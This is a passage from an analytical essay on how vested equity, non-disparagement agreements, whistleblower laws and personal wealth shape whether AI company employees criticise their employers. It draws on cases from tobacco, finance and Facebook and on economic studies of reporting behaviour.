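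OpenAI has since replaced the units with ordinary stock, so the clauses in the Aestas agreement may no longer apply to anyone's holdings. The memo would still make it very hard for the company to justify cancelling someone's vested shares because they criticized it.

### How an unused threat deters

OpenAI's statement that it never cancelled anyone's vested units may well be true, but it doesn't show that the threat to do so was harmless. If the threat had worked on everyone, they would all have signed and kept quiet, and the company would have had no reason to cancel any units.

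Suppose a departing employee has $200,000 in savings and $5 million in vested units. She thinks there is a 10% chance that OpenAI would carry out its threat to cancel the units if she refused to sign, so her expected loss from refusing is $500,000. On the logarithmic measure, the risk is as bad for her as a certain loss of about $1.4 million, because losing the units would take away nearly everything she has.

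She also had little chance to find out whether the company was bluffing. If OpenAI's account is right, nobody had ever lost vested units, which was the best evidence of a bluff. But she had a week to decide, and the threat was more frightening than the company's record warranted because employees who had signed could not discuss the agreement with her.

Many people who leave a company have no serious complaint about it. They give up almost nothing by signing a non-disparagement term, so even a 1% chance of losing $5 million is reason enough to sign. If a former colleague later tells them something alarming, or they change their minds about the company's plans, they have already promised never to criticise it.

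### Anthropic's payments for silence

Anthropic used non-disparagement terms too, but offered money for them instead of threatening to take back vested shares. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, Nanda disclosed that he signed such an agreement when he left in mid-2022 after six months. Anthropic paid him cash, and he had no equity it could threaten to take. Both sides promised not to disparage each other and to keep the agreement's existence secret. The terms let him report crimes, regulatory breaches and other matters that British whistleblowing law protects. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer to advise him.

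Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied publicly in July 2024 that the company had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity. He said it had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, and had been removing them since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed them was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

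McCandlish also wrote that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them, but Nanda's expressly required both sides to keep its existence confidential. Anthropic later said it would continue to honour its own obligations under mutual agreements, which left some doubt about whether former employees could criticise it on subjects other than safety. Nanda asked to be released completely, and the company agreed.

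Refusing a payment for silence is much easier than refusing to sign when vested shares are at stake. If the recent hire with $200,000 in savings turned down a $50,000 payment, she would give up 0.22 on the logarithmic scale. If refusing to sign put her $2 million in vested shares at risk, she could lose 2.40, about eleven times as much. Loss aversion would widen the gap, because she already thinks of the shares as hers but has never had the $50,000.

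Still, people may accept small payments without much thought. Nanda wrote that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and hadn't seriously considered leaving without signing. Once released from the agreement, he said he had nothing very disparaging to say, though he worried that Anthropic was too willing to push AI capabilities forward and worsen the race between companies. The agreement had kept him from making this mild, useful criticism for two years. Secret agreements also mislead the public, who can't tell whether a former employee is quiet because she is content or because the company paid her.

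### Exit terms at other companies

Less is publicly known about exit terms at other AI companies. TechCrunch reported in 2024 that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, could buy back vested shares for nothing from employees it had dismissed for cause, and could bar people who had broken company policies from its tender offers. These powers resemble OpenAI's, but it is not publicly known whether xAI, Musk's AI company, adopted them.

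Meta and Google are publicly traded, so their employees can sell vested shares on any trading day outside restricted periods. An employee who sells her shares as they vest leaves the company very little it can threaten to take back. Both companies can still offer severance in exchange for silence. In 2025, Meta used a 2017 severance agreement to persuade an arbitrator to stop a former executive from promoting a critical memoir.

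Anthropic's employees are now moving into the same position as Meta's and Google's, though its lock-up delays many of their sales. The stock exchanges require listed companies to claw back only bonuses and similar awards that executives received because of accounting errors. That rule does not let a company take back pay from a researcher for criticising it.

### Whether a court would enforce the threat

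OpenAI backed down before any court decided whether it could cancel vested units. A commenter on the forum post *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* argued that the non-disparagement terms were completely unenforceable, because the original contracts mentioned only a general release, and under contract law one side usually can't add surprise terms later without giving something new in return. But the commenter hadn't seen the contracts and warned that California law might differ. The Aestas agreement also weakens the argument, because it let the company decide what an acceptable release contained.

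California law seems to favour employees whose shares have vested. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the state's Supreme Court let a bank keep the unvested shares of an employee who had resigned, because he hadn't completed the service needed to earn them. By the same reasoning, a company should have trouble taking back shares that an employee has earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

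But Aestas was a Delaware company, and Delaware's courts are more willing to enforce a forfeiture that both sides agreed to. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court let a financial partnership withhold payments from former partners who had joined competitors, and the court did not first review whether the condition was reasonable. That case was about competition, and a court might be less willing to enforce a penalty for criticism, especially criticism about public safety.

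An employee with a week to decide couldn't have settled any of this. The release also required disputes to go to private arbitration and made the loser pay the winner's legal costs, so even a strong case was risky to bring.

### Laws that protect reports to authorities

Some laws override these contracts, but mainly for people who report to an authority. The table covers three sets of rules in force in late 2026 and one bill in Congress.

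| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Remedy for lost shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 and the Dodd-Frank Act | Anyone reporting to the SEC, including staff of private companies | Possible breaches of securities law | The rule gives employees no claim of their own; the Act offers reinstatement and double back pay |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | Court orders and lawyers' fees; no express mention of shares |
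| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security flaws, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, former workers, contractors and shareholders, among others | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Compensation under national law |

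The SEC, the American securities regulator, adopted Rule 21F-17 in 2011. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained that OpenAI's agreements broke this rule. They said employees had to waive their right to SEC whistleblower rewards and needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to the authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

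The leaked release supports part of the complaint. It allowed former employees to give information to any government agency, but made them waive any money they might recover when an agency acted on their behalf. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over similar separation agreements, which let employees file reports but made them give up the rewards. The SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, so these rewards can be large. But a fine the size of Monolith's would hardly matter to a company as valuable as OpenAI.

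Anthropic's listing gave its employees further protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders, even if they tell only a supervisor. An employee who wins a claim is entitled to be restored to the position she would have been in, which could include receiving shares that would have vested if the company hadn't dismissed her. If an Anthropic researcher believes the company has misled investors about a model's safety, she now has a good legal reason to say so in a memo.

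SB 53, a California law on AI, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from using contracts or retaliation to stop covered employees from reporting catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague who can investigate. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

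The remedy SB 53 specifies is a court order. A quick order could be valuable to a fired researcher, because her shares can start vesting again once the company takes her back. If the case takes three years, she might miss the vesting of most of a four-year grant, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether she can recover those shares. California's older whistleblower law allows damages and protects every employee, not only safety staff, but the report must concern something the employee reasonably believes to be illegal.

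The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would go further. It would cover contractors and engineers with no safety duties, and let them report to Congress as well as to regulators or their managers. Employers couldn't make them waive these rights or take their claims to private arbitration. The bill also provides for double back pay and damages. If courts count only salary as back pay, the damages would matter more to most researchers.

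The EU's AI Act extended the Whistleblower Directive to cover breaches of the Act from August 2026. The directive requires employers to prove that any punishment of a whistleblower was unrelated to the report, and employees can't sign away their rights under it. But EU countries apply the directive through their own national laws, so it would probably protect an engineer in Dublin more than one in San Francisco.

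### Lawful dangers and public criticism

In the open letter of June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks the employees worried about weren't yet regulated.

SB 53 closes part of this gap. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that skips a promised test breaks the law, and a covered employee can report it. But an employee who thinks the promised tests are too weak has a much harder case. The company has kept its promise, so she would have to show reasonable cause to believe its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A general fear that the industry is moving too fast probably isn't specific enough. Securities law has a similar limit, since a company that honestly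 tells investors its products may be dangerous hasn't deceived them.

The American laws also do little for people who go public. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, posted his warning on social media. SB 53 would probably not have covered him, because assessing safety risks wasn't his job and a public post isn't a report to an authority. Even the proposed federal act would have protected him only if he had reported his concerns to one of the recipients it names.

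The European directive protects a worker who goes public if the authorities don't act on her report in time, usually within three months, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. This would help an engineer who finds that her company is about to release a model in breach of the AI Act, but it wouldn't protect her for arguing that the Act is too weak.

California law may protect employees who make political statements in public. Employers there can't fire people for political activity, which the state's Supreme Court interpreted in 1979 to include publicly supporting a cause. An employee fired for signing a letter that asks the government to regulate AI could therefore have a claim. The law may not cover criticism of the company's own products, which is less obviously political.

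Disclosures to outside safety groups are the hardest case. After OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026, Balesni wrote that the company had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to such groups. He denied sharing its intellectual property and called the dismissals pretextual, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. All three worked on safety, so SB 53 might well cover them. But the law doesn't list private non-profits such as METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, among the recipients of protected reports.

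The three also said they had talked to board members and senior executives about their outside contacts. If they warned about catastrophic risk in those conversations, SB 53 might protect the warnings. They would first have to show that the warnings contributed to their dismissal, which is difficult when the company gives a different reason. OpenAI would then have to give clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

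Removing non-disparagement terms from exit papers doesn't help with this sort of dispute, because employees still promise to keep company information confidential. Wang warned former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Employees who believe Wang will probably be more careful about what they tell evaluators, even if their vested shares are safe and no contract forbids them to criticise the company.

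## What speaking out has cost whistleblowers in tobacco, finance and social media

OpenAI says it never cancelled a departing employee's vested units, so its former staff could only guess what criticism would have cost them. The consequences for whistleblowers in tobacco, banking and social media are better documented, because their employers sued them, threatened their benefits or fought them in court for years. The amount of money they lost and the help they got varied enormously.

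### A tobacco scientist's severance

Jeffrey Wigand earned $300,000 a year as head of research at Brown & Williamson, then America's third-largest tobacco company, where he ran a department of 243 people. The company fired him in March 1993, after he argued with its president about an additive that caused tumours in rats and mice. By early 1995 he was teaching at a high school in Louisville, Kentucky, for $30,000 a year, according to *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (Brenner, 1996).

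Wigand lost his salary more than two years before he gave the television interview that made him famous, so speaking out does not account for the whole $270,000 difference. In between, he still had his severance package to lose, including medical benefits for his family. One of his daughters had spina bifida. When he complained about the package to a friend at the company, the friend repeated the remark, and several months later Brown & Williamson sued him for breach of contract and threatened to take the medical benefits away. Wigand then signed a lifelong confidentiality agreement.

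The threat of losing his severance benefits delayed his public warning by about a year, much as unvested shares might have. In April 1994 he watched the company's chief executive tell Congress that nicotine was not addictive, which he believed was a lie. He couldn't criticise the executive publicly without risking his daughter's medical insurance, and he told a CBS producer that he couldn't discuss the company until his severance ended in March 1995. But within about two months of the hearing he was reportedly advising the Food and Drug Administration confidentially, after it promised to protect his identity.

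After Wigand spoke to CBS, he needed protection he couldn't afford. Brown & Williamson obtained a court order to silence him, and its investigators compiled a 500-page dossier that accused him of shoplifting, fraud and much else. The lawyer Richard Scruggs, who had made a fortune suing asbestos companies, represented Wigand for free. Scruggs also hired a private investigator, whose staff of seven checked the dossier's claims. The Wall Street Journal checked the claims itself and published a harshly sceptical article about the dossier.

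Scruggs had his own reason to help, since he was one of the main lawyers in Mississippi's lawsuit against the tobacco industry and Wigand was a valuable witness. A whistleblower whose information is less useful in a large lawsuit may have to pay for all of this herself.

Money wouldn't have solved another of Wigand's problems. CBS held back his interview until the Wall Street Journal had published part of his testimony, because the network's lawyers feared that Brown & Williamson would sue it for persuading him to break his agreement. Even a wealthy whistleblower may depend on a newspaper or broadcaster that is afraid of being sued.

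Brown & Williamson dropped its case against Wigand as a condition of the settlement the industry reached with the states in June 1997. He told Brenner that if the company had left him alone after firing him, he would probably have found another job and gone away. The company's threats were meant to keep him quiet, but they may have helped push him to speak out.

### Rewards in finance

American authorities pay some financial whistleblowers a share of the money they help recover. The best-known reward went to Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at the Swiss bank UBS, which helped rich Americans hide money from the tax authorities. In 2007 he reported the bank to the Justice Department, the Senate, the SEC and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2008, according to Accounting Today, and a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison in August 2009 (The World, 2016).

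Birkenfeld entered prison in January 2010 and left in August 2012. The next month his lawyers announced that the IRS had awarded him $104 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IRS awards UBS whistleblower Bradley Birkenfeld $104 million* (2012). By then UBS had paid a $780 million fine and agreed to hand over the names of 4,450 American clients.

He went to prison for his part in the conspiracy, not for reporting it, though prosecutors might never have charged him if he had kept quiet. An AI researcher who has broken no law wouldn't run that risk. The timing of the award is more relevant to her, since it came five years after his first reports. His lawyers said it was the first under the IRS's whistleblower law, so he had no earlier payment to go by when he decided to talk.

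Eric Ben-Artzi, a risk specialist at Deutsche Bank, accused the bank of overvaluing a $120 billion portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts that insure against borrowers' failure to pay. In May 2015 the bank agreed to pay the SEC $55 million, without admitting wrongdoing. The SEC offered whistleblowers $16.5 million, half of it to Ben-Artzi. DW's *Deutsche Bank whistleblower spurns reward* (2016) reports that he refused his half, although he said he needed the money, because he would not "join the looting of the very people I was hired to protect". He meant the bank's shareholders, who had paid the fine while the managers he held responsible paid nothing.

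Ben-Artzi's half of the $16.5 million award was $8.25 million, but he estimated that he would keep only $3.5 million after paying lawyers, expert advisers and his ex-wife, according to ProMarket. They still had claims on the money after he refused it. Euromoney reported that he was waiting to hear what the SEC would do with whatever remained once his lawyers and ex-wife had been paid.

Neither view about wealth easily explains his refusal. He wasn't rich, the money was legally his, and nobody had asked him to keep quiet in return. He seems to have cared more about fairness than about $3.5 million, as the third view would predict for at least some people.

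Michael Winston, an executive at the mortgage lender Countrywide, sued after losing his job, claiming that the company had retaliated against him for objecting to its conduct. A California jury awarded him about $3.8 million in 2011, but an appeals court overturned the verdict two years later, and he ended up with nothing. Anyone who relies on a court to compensate her for her losses also needs to be able to get by without that money.

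### Former Facebook employees

Frances Haugen, who gave thousands of internal Facebook documents to the Wall Street Journal and American regulators in 2021, comes closest to fitting the argument that wealth frees people to speak out. She told the New York Times that she would be fine for the foreseeable future because she had bought cryptocurrency "at the right time". Al-Arshani reports in *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says she's supporting herself with crypto she purchased* that she had moved to Puerto Rico, partly because of a health problem, and accepted outside help only for travel and similar costs.

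Facebook had no control over her cryptocurrency, but a fall in the market could still reduce her wealth. She didn't say which currency she had bought, but Bitcoin lost about three-quarters of its value in the year after November 2021. Her remark shows that the gains made speaking out easier to live with. It doesn't show that they caused her to speak out, because she didn't say she would have kept quiet without them.

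Haugen also had rich allies. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, had given $150,000 to Whistleblower Aid, the group that provided her lawyers, and his philanthropic organisation Luminate handled her dealings with the European press and governments, according to The Hill's *Ebay founder funding Facebook whistleblower*. Many corporate whistleblowers lack this advantage, as RealClearPolicy's *The Tech Billionaire Aiding the Facebook Whistleblower* (2021) pointed out.

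Sophie Zhang, a junior data scientist at Facebook, found that politicians in several countries were using fake accounts on the site to manipulate public opinion. When she left in 2020, she declined $64,000 in severance because she would have had to promise not to disparage the company (Graziosi, 2021). Facebook had fired her, according to Fox Business' *Facebook whistleblower turned down $64G severance package*, so she had no salary when she refused.

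Like refusing Anthropic's payments for silence, refusing the $64,000 put none of her existing wealth at risk, but that is a lot of money for someone without a job.

### Sarah Wynn-Williams and Meta

Facebook, now Meta, fired its director of global public policy, Sarah Wynn-Williams, in August 2017. In *Sarah Wynn-Williams v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a lawsuit filed in June 2026, Wynn-Williams (2026) alleges that the company fired her while she was gathering evidence that her manager had sexually harassed her. A month before firing her, Facebook told her that its own investigation had found no misconduct.

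The dismissal cost her 13,167 unvested restricted stock units, which she values at about $8 million today. They were worth roughly $2.2 million at the time, at about $168 a share. The larger figure assumes she would have kept every share for almost nine years, which few employees do. But it shows how a loss can keep growing in a former employee's mind if the company prospers after she leaves.

Two weeks after her dismissal, she signed a severance agreement in which she promised not to criticize the company. She alleges that she had no real choice. She was still ill after nearly dying in childbirth the year before, and Facebook would continue health cover for her and her two young children only if she signed. She also had to sign before she could claim back more than $300,000 in business expenses she had paid herself, including hotel rooms for Mark Zuckerberg. She says Facebook then refused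 to repay $310,953 of this.

Wynn-Williams gives unusually direct support to the view that shares bind employees. She says she found it hard to leave, despite serious misgivings, partly because she would have lost unvested equity fundamental to her family's financial security. But she also mentions her health, her immigration status and her hope of changing the company from within. She also has a legal interest in stressing the pressure she was under, because she wants the court to cancel the agreement on the ground that she signed it under duress.

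Her account also illustrates how discretionary grants can reward people for avoiding trouble. In February 2016, while she was keeping quiet about the alleged harassment, she received the top performance rating available to her and a share grant at the top of the range. A year later, while the company was looking into her manager's conduct, he gave her the lowest rating of her career there. This doesn't prove that the ratings depended on her silence, but an employee who watched it happen might reasonably conclude that they did.

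When Wynn-Williams published her memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025, Meta took her to arbitration. Fortune (2025) reported that an arbitrator barred her from promoting the book while the case continued and from making disparaging comments about the company. He couldn't stop the book because the publisher had never signed the severance agreement, and the book became a bestseller.

*‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta is seeking $50,000 from Wynn-Williams for each breach of the agreement. The company replied that she had accepted a large severance payment years ago and had written a book full of false claims. In an earlier letter to Zuckerberg, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), the Republican senator Chuck Grassley wrote that Meta's tactics were clearly aimed at silencing her.

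A penalty for each statement is unusually hard to cover with savings, because a critic may owe more each time she speaks. The hypothetical Anthropic researcher, with $3.8 million in secure wealth after her first sale, could pay for 76 statements at the $50,000 each that Meta claims. A single long interview might contain a dozen. To collect from Wynn-Williams, Meta would first have to win its claim and then enforce it in Britain, where she lives.

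Speaking out has also hurt her in ways that don't depend on whether Meta wins. She earns her living partly from public appearances, and she says that Meta's representatives have attended and photographed them. Ortutay reports that Meta complained about a British festival because she sat on a panel there with critics of the company, even though she said nothing.

Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued its owner, Meta, in September 2025, alleging that it had fired him earlier that year for warning that some 1,500 engineers could reach users' data without proper controls. Meta said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Baig sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and asked for his job back as well as lost pay. He had raised his concerns inside the company and with regulators while he still worked there, which put his salary and unvested shares at risk. Wigand and Haugen no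 longer had these at stake when they went public.

| Whistleblower and employer | What they lost or refused | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson | His salary, which fell from $300,000 to $30,000 | Severance until March 1995, then free legal help |
| Bradley Birkenfeld, UBS | About two and a half years in prison | $104 million from the IRS |
| Eric Ben-Artzi, Deutsche Bank | About $3.5 million of an SEC award, which he refused | Nothing from the award for himself |
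| Michael Winston, Countrywide | His job and a $3.8 million verdict, reversed on appeal | Nothing from the verdict |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Her job, which she had left before going public | Legal and publicity help from groups that Pierre Omidyar backed |
| Sophie Zhang, Facebook | $64,000 in severance, which she refused | No severance |
| Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook | Unvested shares then worth about $2.2 million and, she says, $310,953 in expenses | Severance of undisclosed size |
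| Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp | His job | Lost pay and reinstatement, if he wins |

### Insiders in drug fraud cases

Famous cases are a poor guide to what usually happens, since people remember whistleblowers who won fortunes or lost everything. Aaron Kesselheim, David Studdert and Michelle Mello interviewed a less selective group of 26 people for *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010). These people had helped to bring fraud cases against drug companies, all settled between 2001 and early 2009. An American law lets private individuals bring such cases on the government's behalf and keep part of the money it recovers.

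Of the 26 people, 22 were insiders at the companies, and 18 of those had first tried to fix the problem internally. None of the 26 said the prospect of a reward had motivated them. They cited integrity, public safety, justice and a wish to protect themselves from blame. People who have just collected a large reward have a reason to play down its importance, but the 18 insiders' earlier attempts support their account, because a complaint to a manager earns no reward.

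Their payments ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million. Most still thought the money was small compared with the time the case took and the damage to their careers. Thirteen reported stress-related health problems, and six reported divorce, serious marital strain or other family conflict. Some had lost their homes or retirement savings before the money arrived.

The median payment is close to the secure wealth of the invented researcher after her first sale. But she would have that money from the start, whereas these whistleblowers went through years of litigation before receiving anything. Having $3 million in the first year could keep someone from losing a house or emptying a pension, and perhaps prevent some of the arguments at home that come with those losses. It is much less clear that the money would prevent damage to a career.

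The study included only cases that ended in settlements. Whistleblowers whose cases failed, or who gave up, would have had the same stress and no payment, so the financial results for all whistleblowers must be worse than these. The health and family figures may overstate the harm if people with painful stories were more willing to be interviewed. With 26 interviews and no comparison group of colleagues who kept quiet, the study can't show how much of the illness or divorce would have happened anyway.

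### Costs that savings can cover

Pay is the easiest loss to measure. Wigand's salary fell by $270,000 a year. Ignoring tax and interest, $3.8 million would cover that loss for about 14 years, while a recent hire's $200,000 in savings would cover it for nine months.

Legal fees can exceed living costs. A three-year dispute costing $500,000 a year in fees would use up about two-fifths of the invented researcher's $3.8 million. The recent hire would run out of money in five months and have to settle, find a backer or stop. Most of the whistleblowers in the table could not have matched their employers' spending, which is why free legal help mattered so much to Wigand and Haugen.

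Health cover is easier to buy without an employer than it was in Wigand's day. Since 2014, American insurers have had to accept customers regardless of their medical history, so a researcher with savings could buy a policy for a child with spina bifida. Federal law also lets most dismissed employees stay on their employer's plan for up to 18 months if they pay the full premium. Wynn-Williams's experience suggests that the threat of losing cover still works on someone who is ill and short of cash, but it should have little effect on a person with several million dollars.

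Savings can also buy some protection from harassment. Wigand received death threats and found a bullet in his letterbox, and a former Secret Service agent guarded him for a time. He had to move into a hotel and then a two-bedroom flat. A rich whistleblower could have moved the whole family somewhere safer, but would still have had to explain to the children why they were leaving.

### Costs that savings cannot cover

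Wigand loved his new job as a teacher, but he never got his old career back. He had given two senior people in the tobacco business as references and was surprised when no other corporation hired him. When he joined Brown & Williamson, friends had warned him that he would never be able to return to health care, so he may have been shut out as much for having worked in tobacco as for his quarrel with the industry. A few million dollars would have let him retire comfortably, but it wouldn't have got him back into a laboratory with a $30 million budget.

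Money can relieve only part of the strain on a whistleblower's family. Wigand's wife feared a lawsuit and losing the medical benefits, and savings might have eased those fears. But the marriage had been in trouble since their daughter's diagnosis, and he kept much of what he was doing from her. After the bullet arrived, he said, she told him he had put the family in danger and she wanted him out of the house. They both blamed Brown & Williamson for the strain on their marriage.

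Ben-Artzi faced the loneliness that Euromoney describes as part of being a whistleblower. Colleagues stop calling, and old friends at the company may be under orders not to talk. For an AI researcher whose partner and flatmates work at the same laboratory, this isolation could be the worst consequence of speaking out, and her wealth would not reduce it.

Speaking out can also put a whistleblower's immigration status at risk, and wealth only partly protects against this. Wynn-Williams depended on Facebook's sponsorship to become an American citizen, and her husband's right to stay depended on her. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreigners too. Holders of the main visa for skilled workers usually have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job, and although money can pay for a good immigration lawyer, it doesn't extend that deadline.

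### How far the record applies to AI researchers

AI researchers who speak out should find it much easier than Wigand did to earn a living afterwards, because companies compete so hard to hire them. Even a job paying a tenth of their former salary and shares might be well paid by ordinary standards. Fear of ending up on a teacher's salary is therefore a weak reason for an experienced AI researcher to keep quiet, at least while demand for researchers lasts.

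But if the few companies that build the most advanced models all decide they can't trust her, neither her savings nor her other job offers will get her back inside. Similarly, Wigand could still advise regulators and broadcasters, and CBS paid him about $1,000 a day to interpret another tobacco company's documents, but he no longer knew what was happening inside the industry's laboratories.

A smear campaign like Brown & Williamson's would be riskier for an AI company than it was for a tobacco company, because AI companies depend on the goodwill of a few thousand scientists who could quickly leave for a competitor. An AI company that circulated a 500-page dossier about a respected researcher might lose more staff over the dossier than over her criticism.

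Meta is a partial exception, because it competes for AI researchers and has still pursued Wynn-Williams. She says she relied on the company's assurances when she decided to publish. Meta had told shareholders in 2022 that it didn't require employment agreements with non-disparagement clauses that would prevent staff from discussing workplace conduct, but it then enforced her 2017 severance agreement. Former OpenAI employees are probably safer relying on that company's promise of May 2024, because OpenAI wrote to them directly and named the terms it would not enforce, while Meta had made only a general statement of policy.

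AI researchers are also less likely to receive a reward. Birkenfeld and the drug company insiders exposed conduct that broke the law and cost the government money, so their rewards could come out of a fine or settlement. A researcher who persuades the public that a lawful model is too dangerous to release would have to cover her losses from her own savings or find someone like Omidyar to help.

The amounts at stake are also much larger. At Anthropic's listing, the invented researcher's unvested holding of $16.8 million equalled 56 years of Wigand's salary at Brown & Williamson, without adjusting for inflation. None of the people in the table is known to have given up that much by choice.

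All eight had left their jobs before they went public. Baig and Winston say they lost their jobs because they complained internally, but Wigand, Zhang and Wynn-Williams had already been dismissed and had no unvested shares left to protect when they spoke out publicly. The record is therefore much more useful to an AI researcher who has already left than to one who is still employed with $16.8 million unvested, because hardly any of the eight had to decide whether to go public with that much at stake.

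## Whether wealthier insiders are more willing to speak: the evidence

Famous cases can't show whether money makes people more willing to speak, because there are no records of the colleagues who kept quiet. Larger studies come closer to showing this by counting complaints before and after a change in how much people are likely to lose by complaining.

The effect of extra money depends heavily on its form. Suppose the recent hire with $0.2 million in savings and $2 million at stake gets another $1 million. It could come as savings, as shares she would lose by dissenting, or as a payment she receives only if she speaks out. The table shows her loss from dissent in each case on the logarithmic scale.

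| Form of the extra $1 million | Wealth if she keeps quiet | Wealth if she dissents | Loss from dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra money | $2.2 million | $0.2 million | 2.40 |
| Savings | $3.2 million | $1.2 million | 0.98 |
| Shares in her employer | $3.2 million | $0.2 million | 2.77 |
| Payment for speaking out | $2.2 million | $1.2 million | 0.61 |

Either extra savings or extra shares would bring her wealth to $3.2 million, but the savings cut her loss from dissent by more than half, while the shares increase it. So a study that finds workers complain more when they have outside money to fall back on and a study that finds employees with more shares complain less can both be right.

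### Security from outside the company

American states set their own unemployment benefits and raise them at different times. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases to test whether employees are more willing to report unsafe workplaces when they would lose less income by losing their job. After benefits rose, employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints had merit. The effect was concentrated in firms with poor employee relations or weak internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation was more likely.

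This is the best evidence that financial security frees people to speak. Higher benefits gave nobody a new reason to report a hazard, so some employees must already have had one and kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs. An undated seminar abstract of the same research, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, rules out another explanation, that generous benefits make workplaces more dangerous, for example because workers take less care. It also estimates that complaints would rise by 36.9% if a law completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs. That figure is an extrapolation, since unemployment benefits replace only part of a worker's pay for a limited time.

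The sums are tiny compared with pay at AI companies. California pays at most $450 a week in unemployment benefits for 26 weeks, or $11,700, which is less than two weeks' base pay for a staff engineer at Anthropic. An increase in state benefits won't lead any researcher there to speak out. The study is relevant to such a researcher only if having a few million dollars in the bank affects her willingness to speak out in the same way that a few thousand dollars in benefits affects a factory worker's.

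In *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, Dahl and Knepper (2021) studied what happens to reporting when workers have less financial security. After the recession of 2007–2009, North Carolina cut its unemployment insurance by half. Unreported harassment can't be counted, so they looked at how selective the formal charges were. If people with weaker cases stop filing, the remaining charges will be stronger on average. Selectivity rose by more than 30% after the cut. It also rose with unemployment, especially in workplaces with more male managers.

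The measure is indirect, because charges would also get stronger if the harassment itself got worse. As a check, a later version, Dahl and Knepper (2022), compares the number of charges with Google searches for "sexual harassment in the workplace". Searches jumped relative to charges during the recession, as they would if harassment continued and fewer victims reported it. The unemployment result is perhaps more relevant to AI researchers than the benefits result, since it suggests that people speak more freely when they could easily find another job.

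Both studies concern harm to the person complaining or to her coworkers. A worker beside an unguarded saw has an obvious personal interest in reporting it. An AI researcher who fears a catastrophe shares that danger with everyone else, so she faces all the repercussions of speaking out and gets very little of the benefit.

Lottery prizes are a purer example of secure wealth because people win them by chance. David Cesarini and colleagues, in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), compared Swedish players who had the same chances of winning but won different amounts. Winning reduced annual pre-tax earnings by about 1.1% of the prize, which would be about $11,000 a year for a $1 million prize.

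In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income* (2021), Mikhail Golosov and colleagues found a larger response among lottery winners in the United States. They compared winners with people who won in other years. An extra dollar of unearned income reduced earnings from work by about 50 cents, and higher-income households cut back more.

The hypothetical researcher has $3.8 million in secure wealth after her first sale. Because of it, she would earn about $42,000 a year less by the Swedish estimate, or about $76,000 less by the American estimate if her money returned 4% a year. These reductions are roughly a tenth and a fifth of a staff engineer's base pay. They are averages, so most people could be working slightly less, or a few could be stopping altogether. Lottery winners with ordinary jobs may also be a poor guide to people who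 love their work and earn far more.

The lottery studies measured earnings, and nobody knows whether the winners argued more with their bosses. But the results make it unlikely that a few million dollars would stop most researchers from wanting to work, so even a researcher who no longer needs her salary may want to avoid being fired.

### Shares in the company

A company that exaggerates its profits usually pushes up its share price. Employees with stock options gain while the deception lasts and lose when someone exposes it. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) examined whether companies use options to discourage employees from exposing the deception, in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*.

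The study began with 784 class actions in which shareholders accused 663 companies of misreporting between 1996 and 2011. The cases covered 1,243 years of alleged violations (Athens CEO, *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few*, 2016). In the years of the alleged violations, the companies gave ordinary employees more stock options than comparable companies did, and more than they gave in other years. Fortune (2017) put the increase at 14%.

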